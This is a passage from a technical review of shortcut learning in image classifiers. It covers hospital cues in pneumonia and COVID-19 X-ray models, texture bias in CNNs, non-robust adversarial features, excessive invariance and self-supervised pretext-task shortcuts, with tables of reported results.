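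*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed that biologists use this difference by running one general animal detector everywhere and training a classifier for each new region on a smaller set of labelled images. Researchers still test models on the original photographs. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with pictures from the Serengeti to measure how well a model performs when the continent changes.

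### The cow on the beach

The evidence in Beery and colleagues' paper comes from camera traps. The paper does not include a classifier that told cows from camels by the colour of the ground, though people often credit them with one. Its first figure is an illustration showing three photographs of cows, with labels from Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow in a pasture, the top labels include "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five are "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third picture, also by the sea, they include "mammal" but not "cow".

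The example of cows and camels comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a training method that looks for cues that stay reliable across several sets of data. Arjovsky and colleagues described a training set with most of its cows in green pastures and most of its camels in deserts. A network trained on it would learn to call green landscapes cows and beige ones camels, and would then fail on cows on sandy beaches. They introduced this as "a thought experiment" but described the outcome as if it had happened ("we observe that the model fails"), which may be why readers remember it as an experimental result.

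*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) cites both papers for the example and turns it into artificial data, using lists of numbers instead of pictures. The background numbers are on a scale a hundred times larger than the animal numbers, which deliberately makes the background easier to learn. Like the tank legend, the story has changed as it was retold, but the camera-trap results do show classifiers failing in new places.

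### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues claimed "radiologist-level pneumonia detection" on chest X-rays in the title of their paper on a network called CheXNet. They had trained and tested it on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reproduced the model and tested it on X-rays from other hospitals. Their 158,323 X-rays came from three American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia.

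| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all of the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling may also account for some of the difference. A program labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays from the radiologists' written reports, and it counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. The preprint *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes a check on 122 reports, in which the program missed 7 of 41 pneumonia cases and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81.

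Zech and colleagues trained one model on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. They kept the Indiana data for testing. These are the AUCs:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

They compared each model's score on its own kind of data with its score on data from elsewhere, for a total of five comparisons. The outside score was significantly lower in three of them. The other two tested the single-hospital models at Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so even a sizeable drop could have gone undetected.

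The pooled model's score dropped the most, from 0.931 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test to 0.815 at Indiana. But 0.815 is the highest of the three scores at Indiana, so training on both hospitals does not seem to have made the model worse there. The 0.931 is odd because the same model scored only 0.733 on the NIH part of the combined test and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part.

### Ranking patients by hospital

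This happens because of how AUC treats patients from different hospitals. Suppose two hospitals each supply scans from 100 patients, and 30 patients at the first have pneumonia but only one at the second does. A model ignores the scans and gives every patient at the first hospital the same high score and every patient at the second the same low score. The 31 sick and 169 healthy patients form 31 × 169 = 5,239 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient.

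| Sick patient | Healthy patient | Number of pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| first hospital | second hospital | 30 × 99 = 2,970 | right |
| first hospital | first hospital | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | tied |
| second hospital | second hospital | 1 × 99 = 99 | tied |
| second hospital | first hospital | 1 × 70 = 70 | wrong |

A tie counts as half a right answer, so the AUC is (2,970 + 2,199/2) / 5,239, or about 0.78. That is higher than the NIH model's score at any single hospital in the study, even though this model can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital.

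Zech and colleagues did the same thing with their own data, after an outside review of their analysis. They ranked the patients in the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set purely by the pneumonia rate of their hospital and got an AUC of 0.861. The calculation can be shortened to

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of the sick who come from the high-rate hospital − share of the healthy who do)

In the full dataset, Mount Sinai supplied 91.5 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20.1 per cent of those without, which gives 0.857. This is higher than in the made-up example mainly because NIH contributed so many healthy patients.

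The same arithmetic comes close to explaining the 0.931. At these rates, about three quarters of all pairs have one patient from each hospital, and ranking by hospital gets 98 per cent of those pairs right. The remaining pairs come from a single hospital, where the pooled model's AUC was 0.805 or 0.733. A model that always put Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and used the rest of the scan only to rank patients within a hospital, would score

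0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929

The first weight is the share of pairs with a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient, the second is the share with two Mount Sinai patients, and the third is the share with two NIH patients.

This match doesn't prove that the network worked that way. Pneumonia may have been easier to see in Mount Sinai's patients, who were sicker overall. The Mount Sinai model scored 0.862 on the combined set without training on any NIH scans, so it can't have learned the difference in pneumonia rates from its labels.

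Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled each hospital's pneumonia rate. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5 per cent while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The column for hospital alone is calculated with the formula above.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Model's AUC, both hospitals | Model's AUC, Indiana |
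|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is by far the best evidence in the paper that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The score on the two training hospitals rose whenever their rates differed, whichever hospital had the higher rate, so the rise can't all be due to Mount Sinai's patients being sicker. None of the gain carried over to Indiana. The unequal rates may have made the models worse there, as the score fell from 0.732 to as low as 0.641, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

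### The metal token

A network can use the hospital as a cue only if the scan contains information about which hospital it came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 test X-rays from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

One clue was a small metal token that radiology technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. It appears in a corner of the image and looks different at different hospitals. The picture that made the token famous maps the regions that most affected the output of a network Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. Many retellings say instead that the pneumonia model simply relied on the token. Zech and colleagues also wrote that their networks "did not require this indicator". When they divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each,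 an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

The region count has a weakness. In a deep network, the features for one region also draw on pixels well outside it, so the token could have influenced some neighbouring regions. But the images contained many other clues. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers re-examined the images and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed and had distinctive text on them. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent, compared with 32.8), so even a model built for one hospital could predict pneumonia better by recognising the machine.

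Covering the token would therefore not have solved the problem. If a network can identify the hospital from the general look of an image, removing any one object will not prevent it from doing so.

### COVID-19 scans from two sources

During the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. This is the extreme case of the hospital calculation. The disease rate is 100 per cent in one source and zero in the other, so ranking the X-rays by source alone gives a perfect AUC of 1.

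DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset of the same kind. The negatives were the 112,120 NIH X-rays, and the positives came from an online collection of 408 images, most cropped from figures in scientific publications. They made a second dataset from X-rays taken in the Valencia region of Spain. They expected fewer unintended cues in this one because the positives and negatives came from the same region and research team. But the positives still came from several hospitals, and the negatives from only one.

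DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the training sources, but on the other dataset it fell to 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which dataset was used for training. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half or somewhat more of their advantage over guessing.

A drop like this can have other causes. For example, the published figures may have shown unusually clear cases, making the Spanish images a harder test. But the drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Using simpler models did not reduce the drop either.

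They also altered individual images, a test the camera-trap study lacked. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about even. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers had a significantly larger effect. But the model still gave the positive image a probability of almost 99 per cent with the negative image's marker, so the marker was a strong cue for this model but clearly not the only one. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners multiplied the odds of COVID-19 several hundred times, although the probability stayed below 1 per cent.

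Hospitals often position patients in similar ways, so a cue like this can also work on outside data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it and still pass an external test. Zech and colleagues had made the same point about chest drains as a cue for a collapsed lung. An external test can therefore expose a cue peculiar to one hospital but not one that most hospitals share.

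DeGrave and colleagues took the word "shortcuts" from Geirhos and colleagues' preprint, which was then about six months old. Zech and colleagues had used the term "confounding variables", the usual medical term for outside factors that distort an association. In their preprint, DeGrave and colleagues also summed up the earlier pneumonia work as a finding about text on X-rays, which is another version of the token story. They published the journal version in 2021.

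### Later evidence from medical scans

Later studies have found similar cues in other kinds of scan. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the manufacturer of an MRI scanner and surgeons' pen marks on skin among the cues other researchers have reported. Such cues are hard to trace in public chest X-ray datasets. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most don't record the exposure settings or how the images were processed, and one of the most popular, MIMIC-CXR, has far more intensive-care patients than an ordinary hospital would.

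Changing the network has not removed the problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a comparison by Rafferty and Rajan across four public collections of chest X-rays, in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of collection. It attributes the failures mainly to the datasets. That agrees with DeGrave and colleagues' findings from simpler models, though a weakness shared by all the designs would produce the same result. The paper also reports that Sourget and colleagues found signs of reliance on chest drains in several newer models that learn from images paired with text. They tested these models without further training on the task.

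More careful data collection seems to help with some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks that each test whether one cue, such as an image's sharpness or contrast, separates positive X-rays from negative ones. Both cues did so in COVIDx, a COVID-19 dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. As with the partial-input baselines for language, these tests cover only the cues that somebody thought to look for.

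A lower score on new data doesn't prove that a model relied on a hospital cue. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 model scored an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another. Both sets came from the same institution, which collected them over periods that overlapped by almost a year.

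## Texture bias and other features that people do not use

Around 2018, several research groups found that image classifiers relied on surface texture where people rely on shape. Other groups found that classifiers used patterns too faint for people to see. These cues often belong to the object itself, as skin texture belongs to an elephant. This makes it less obvious that a classifier has gone wrong than when it relies on camera location, or on a hospital's metal token to detect pneumonia.

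Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for image recognition at the time. A CNN applies the same small pattern detectors across an image, and each later layer combines their results over a wider area. The networks learned from ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Many researchers assumed the layers assembled edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects.

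### Recognising objects from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network could classify images without using whole shapes. They built BagNet by altering ResNet-50, a popular CNN, to process each small patch of an image separately. BagNet scores every patch for each of the 1,000 classes, then averages each class's scores across the patches. It ignores where the patches are, so a picture of loose wheels could still score highly as a bicycle. The fastText program had treated the words in SNLI hypotheses in much the same way.

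Researchers often report top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of pictures for which the right class is among the model's five best guesses. Random guessing would score 0.5 per cent. BagNet scored 87.6 per cent with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2 per cent of a 224 by 224 picture. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels it scored 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet, a well-known CNN from 2012.

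Because BagNet averages the evidence from its patches, Brendel and Bethge could see which ones mattered. Many of the strongest patches for the tench, a large fish, showed fingers against a greenish background, because people like to be photographed holding their catch. Text was the main cue for book jackets, so BagNet misclassified a miniskirt as a book jacket in a picture that contained large letters. But it made little use of backgrounds such as the forest behind a deer, so its success did not come mainly from the background cues that Beery and colleagues suspected in camera-trap pictures.

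BagNet resembles a partial-input baseline. It shows that small patches are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet, but not that ordinary CNNs use only small patches. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested ordinary CNNs as well. One of these, VGG-16, scored 90.1 per cent on normal pictures and 79.4 per cent on versions with scrambled shapes, many of which people found hard to recognise. This comparison favours the network somewhat, since the scrambling algorithm preserves statistics of a network's internal activity. Brendel and Bethge also compared masking several patches at once with masking each one separately. For VGG-16, the combined effect was close to the sum of the separate effects when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, as it would be for BagNet. Deeper networks combined distant parts of the picture more.

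Psychologists reached a similar conclusion with different pictures. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues filled the silhouettes of objects with the surface texture of other objects. Shape had some influence on how a CNN classified man-made objects, but little or none on how it classified animals. The networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings at all, though they got some plain silhouettes right. Baker and colleagues suspected that the networks used local shape, such as a stretch of contour, but not the overall arrangement. They tested this by altering silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. One version, described in the later paper *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, scrambled the parts but kept many of the local edges. That paper concludes that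 the networks use local contours but seem to have no access to global shape.

### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) found that CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. They recognised that a network may fail on outline drawings simply because it has never seen one, so they made more natural-looking pictures, known as cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture point to different labels. Robert Geirhos, the lead author, later led the 2020 perspective.

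They began with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They then collected 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. An animal's texture was a close-up of its skin or fur, while the texture for "bottle" was many bottles together. They kept only pictures that four CNNs all classified correctly, so that a network's failure to recognise one of the original pictures could not explain its answer to a picture that combined an object with a texture.

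Next, they combined the pictures using style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the main contours of one picture but gives it the surface appearance of another. One result was a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture, or 1,280 images. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of these and conflicted in the other 1,200.

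Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories.

The shape bias is the share of shape decisions among all decisions that match either cue:

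shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, later repeated the test with their own ResNet-50. For every 1,000 images, it chose the shape category about 117 times and the texture category 484 times, so its shape bias was 117/601, or 19.5 per cent. The measure excludes the other 399 answers, which matched neither cue. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it gives fewer texture answers, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes.

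These are the values that Geirhos and colleagues reported:

| Participants or network | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Another group of people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category. A network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, had a texture bias similar to that of a network trained on ImageNet. The networks' bias depended partly on how the researchers made the images, and was weaker when they filled silhouettes with textures instead of using style transfer.

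### Training on repainted photographs

To find out whether CNNs can use shape, Geirhos and colleagues built a training set in which texture no longer predicts the class. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. The cue-conflict test images were made with a different style-transfer algorithm, so a network could not do well on them just by getting used to the algorithm used for its training set.

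BagNets were used to check that the repainting had worked. The table gives top-5 accuracy in per cent, and the number after "BagNet" is the patch width in pixels.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Small patches of the repainted pictures were no longer enough to classify them, but an ordinary ResNet-50 could still learn to do so. Training on these pictures raised its shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent, so the network's design does not force it to use texture. A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures scored 82.6 per cent on normal photographs, while one trained on normal photographs scored 16.4 per cent on repainted pictures.

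The paper's full title adds that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". The evidence for this is more mixed. The table compares four ways of training a ResNet-50. Accuracy is top-1, which counts only the model's best guess. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds objects in a picture. The corruption error, where lower is better, comes from a benchmark of pictures with noise, blur, snow and similar damage.

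| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then normal again | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network trained only on repainted pictures, which had the 81 per cent shape bias, was no better than the normal one on any of these three measures. The gains came from training on both repainted and normal pictures, and the greater variety of training pictures may explain them just as well as shape does. In separate tests, though, the network trained only on repainted pictures beat the normal one on almost every distortion except blurring.

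### Cropping and other parts of the training recipe

Hermann and colleagues looked for causes of texture bias in the usual way of training CNNs, which does not involve repainted photographs. They first checked whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. One of their tests used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of small S's. When they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small ones, both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

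The biggest cause of texture bias that Hermann and colleagues found was data augmentation, which randomly alters training pictures to add variety. The usual method crops each picture to a random piece covering 8 to 100 per cent of it. A small piece of a cat photograph may show plenty of fur but no recognisable outline, so texture becomes the more reliable cue. When they cropped pictures around the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 70.7 per cent.

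They then added one change after another to the usual recipe. The last column shows accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes, and the training set contained no sketches.

| Training recipe | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
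| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + stronger augmentation | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Colour distortion and blur did not lower ImageNet accuracy, but the later changes did. Anyone who chose a recipe by its ImageNet score alone would therefore keep the small crops and much of the texture bias. Shape bias doubled between the third row of the table and the last, but sketch accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, so shape bias is a poor guide to performance on sketches. Even the last network chose the correct shape for only 38.3 per cent of the cue-conflict images.

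The network's design mattered less. Replacing convolution with attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh different parts of its input against each other, lowered the shape bias from 23.2 to 20.2 per cent. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a shape bias of 20.3 per cent.

Hermann and colleagues also found that the networks contained more information about shape than their answers suggested. A simple classifier trained on the activity inside AlexNet identified the shape category of a cue-conflict image with 77.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.6 per cent for texture. Random guesses would be 6.25 per cent accurate. BERT's failure on HANS had followed a similar pattern.

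### A dispute over the measurement

By 2022, researchers had proposed many methods for reducing texture bias but had not agreed on how to test them. *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues, 2022) compared a range of these methods on several datasets and found that some brought no statistically significant improvement.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, disputed the cue-conflict test itself. They pointed out that its "textures" also carry colour and pieces of shape, such as the contours of a chair. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, while the shape appears only once, which gives texture an advantage with a network that adds up local evidence. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also argued that the cue a network follows in a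 forced choice between conflicting cues may differ from the one it needs on normal pictures.

They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They weakened texture by smoothing away fine detail and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took part, choosing from a list of written category names instead of icons. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

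| Participants or network | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

When Burgert and colleagues removed fine texture from images, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy. It lost most of its accuracy when they shuffled small tiles of the images. They concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

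That comparison is uneven because the treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture in a picture, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18 per cent of the shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Shuffling also adds straight edges between tiles, which could themselves confuse a network. The researchers acknowledge that their treatments reduce cues without eliminating them and can add artifacts. They also chose most of their pictures from those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so the set favours pictures that suit such a network.

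Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted small repeated shapes, so a crowd of bottles could be the texture of a bottle. Burgert and colleagues would call some of the same information local shape. The two groups agree more about overall shape. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when the researchers cut each picture into nine pieces and rearranged them. This fits the conclusions of Baker and colleagues and of Brendel and Bethge that CNNs depend heavily on local information.

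The table also shows that newer networks and training methods can come much closer to human results. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, nearly matched people in every column. These percentages are not shape-bias scores, so they cannot be compared with the 22 and 96 per cent from the cue-conflict test. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found less texture bias in vision transformers, which use attention instead of convolution, than in CNNs. But in their own test, the vision transformer ViT did about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training, so better training may account for much of the improvement.

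### Patterns too faint to see

People can see the texture of an elephant's skin even if they pay more attention to its outline, but research on adversarial examples suggests that networks also use patterns people cannot see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the alterations often change patterns that do predict the class. Many researchers had previously regarded the errors as flukes of the training data or of high-dimensional geometry.

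They defined a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number. Suppose the label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

useful: average of y × f(x) > 0

robust: average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) > 0

For example, a classifier might use two features, one based on the animal's outline and one on a faint pattern in the pixels. Both equal 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, so both give perfect scores on an i.i.d. test. If an attacker can shift the outline feature by at most 0.5, its worst-case average is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it is robust. If the same attacker can shift the faint pattern by 2, its worst-case average is 1 − 2 = −1, so it is non-robust, but ordinary training does not discourage a model from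 using it.

To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a picture of, say, a dog and picked another class, such as cat. They changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the picture as a cat, then relabelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on normal pictures with correct labels.

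They picked the new classes in two ways. In one version, the new class was random, so the label had almost no relation to the visible animal. In the other, it followed a fixed rule. For example, all dogs might be labelled "cat" and all cats "bird". The table gives accuracy on normal test pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from a simplified ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
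|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the best evidence. A network that learned the fixed rule from the visible animals would have called every normal dog a cat and scored close to zero. Random guesses on CIFAR-10 would score 10 per cent. The network could only reach 43.7 per cent by learning faint patterns that also occur in normal pictures of the right class. The row for random classes is a little less clear, because Gabriel Goh showed that a small amount of visible information leaks into that version. Such a leak can't explain the result for the fixed rule, because it would lower the score there.

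This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If both learned the same faint patterns, changing those patterns affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures.

Not all adversarial examples use predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular trained network. People can also make sense of some adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments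 in which people guessed what label a computer would give to such images, and their guesses were right well above chance for most of the images.

### Large changes that make no difference

Networks can also make the opposite mistake, giving the same answer when a picture has changed completely. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, and demonstrated it with a network that can be run backwards. The network converts a picture into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information, but uses only some of those numbers to determine the class.

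Jacobsen and colleagues used a network that can run backwards, turning its output numbers into a picture. They combined the numbers that determine the class probabilities for one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. The network was a reasonable classifier, with a top-1 error of 29.5 per cent, compared with 30.4 for a ResNet-18. A similar attack worked on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that cannot run backwards, although the match was approximate.

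They blamed the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for giving a high probability to the correct label. Once a few features are enough for that, the network gains nothing by using the others. To test this, they added a single pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position identified the digit. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training data. When they removed the pixel, the network's error rate rose to 73.8 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent expected from guessing. In another version, each digit had its own kind of background texture during training. When they paired backgrounds and digits at random, the error rate was 87.8 per cent.

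A partial remedy was to penalise the network if a second classifier could work out the label from the numbers the network ignored. In the reversible network, this cut the error rate from 57.1 to 34.7 per cent with the pixel removed, and from 73.7 to 60.0 per cent with random backgrounds.

Making a network less sensitive to changes that don't matter can make it more likely to miss changes that do. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist small alterations were more vulnerable to changes that alter the correct answer than networks without this training. A network that learns to keep its answer under every small change will also keep it when a small change turns one digit into another.

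### A shortcut, or only a difference from people

The planted pixel and the fingers around the tench are clearly shortcuts, because nobody wants a classifier to depend on them. Texture is harder to call a shortcut, because it predicts the class in real photographs and usually belongs to the object.

Texture is arguably a legitimate cue that people happen to use less. An elephant has the same skin wherever it is photographed, while the background changes. ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar shapes, and Hermann and colleagues point out that a model may need texture to distinguish them. Burgert and colleagues found that networks depended on texture much more for satellite images, where fields and housing look like repeated patterns, than for everyday objects. The cue-conflict test does not show an error either, because a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, unlike the sentence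 pairs in HANS. Ilyas and colleagues make a similar argument about non-robust features, saying that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

The designers wanted a model that recognises objects, and a rule based on texture fails on pictures where recognition should still be possible, such as a sketch of a cat, which has a correct label. A ResNet-50 with the usual training scored 76.6 per cent on photographs and 22.4 per cent on sketches. Geirhos and colleagues add that rain, snow and noise disturb texture more than shape. They had already suggested in this paper that networks might be taking a "shortcut" by using texture.

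The second answer is right for anyone who needs a classifier to work on sketches or pictures taken in bad weather, but the evidence for it has to come from tests on those pictures, not from the shape-bias score. Low accuracy on sketches does not prove that texture is the cause, because sketches also differ from the training images in other ways. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that texture is part of the cause, since applying colour distortion and blur to the training images raised sketch accuracy from 22.4 to 29.0 per cent, with no sketches in the training set. For someone who only sorts ordinary photographs, the i.i.d. test would not have missed any fault in the same network.

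## How the 2020 perspective defined a shortcut

Whether texture counts as a shortcut depends partly on what the word means. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues defined a shortcut by which tests a model passes and which it fails. The word already had narrower technical meanings in two fields that the earlier examples don't cover.

### Earlier uses of the word

One of these fields is self-supervised vision, which trains networks on pictures without human labels. Researchers invent a "pretext task" whose answers a program can generate, hoping that a network will have to learn about objects to solve it. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), Doersch, Gupta and Efros cut two square patches out of a photograph and trained a CNN to predict which of eight positions one occupied relative to the other. A network could do this by recognising an eye and a paw and working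 out which belongs on top, but it could also match a line or texture that runs from one patch into the next, without recognising anything. Doersch and colleagues called solutions like that "trivial" shortcuts. To prevent them, they left a gap of half a patch between the two squares and shifted each square at random by up to seven pixels.

The network found another way to do the task, using the faint colour fringes that some camera lenses create by shrinking the green part of an image slightly towards the centre. The fringes indicate which part of the lens each patch came from, which makes the relative position of two patches easy to work out. To check this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict the absolute position of a single patch. On the tenth of photographs with the most accurate predictions, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.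 Selecting the best tenth makes the network look more accurate than it was overall, but the error rose to 0.321 when they removed the colour difference, so the fringes do seem to have helped.

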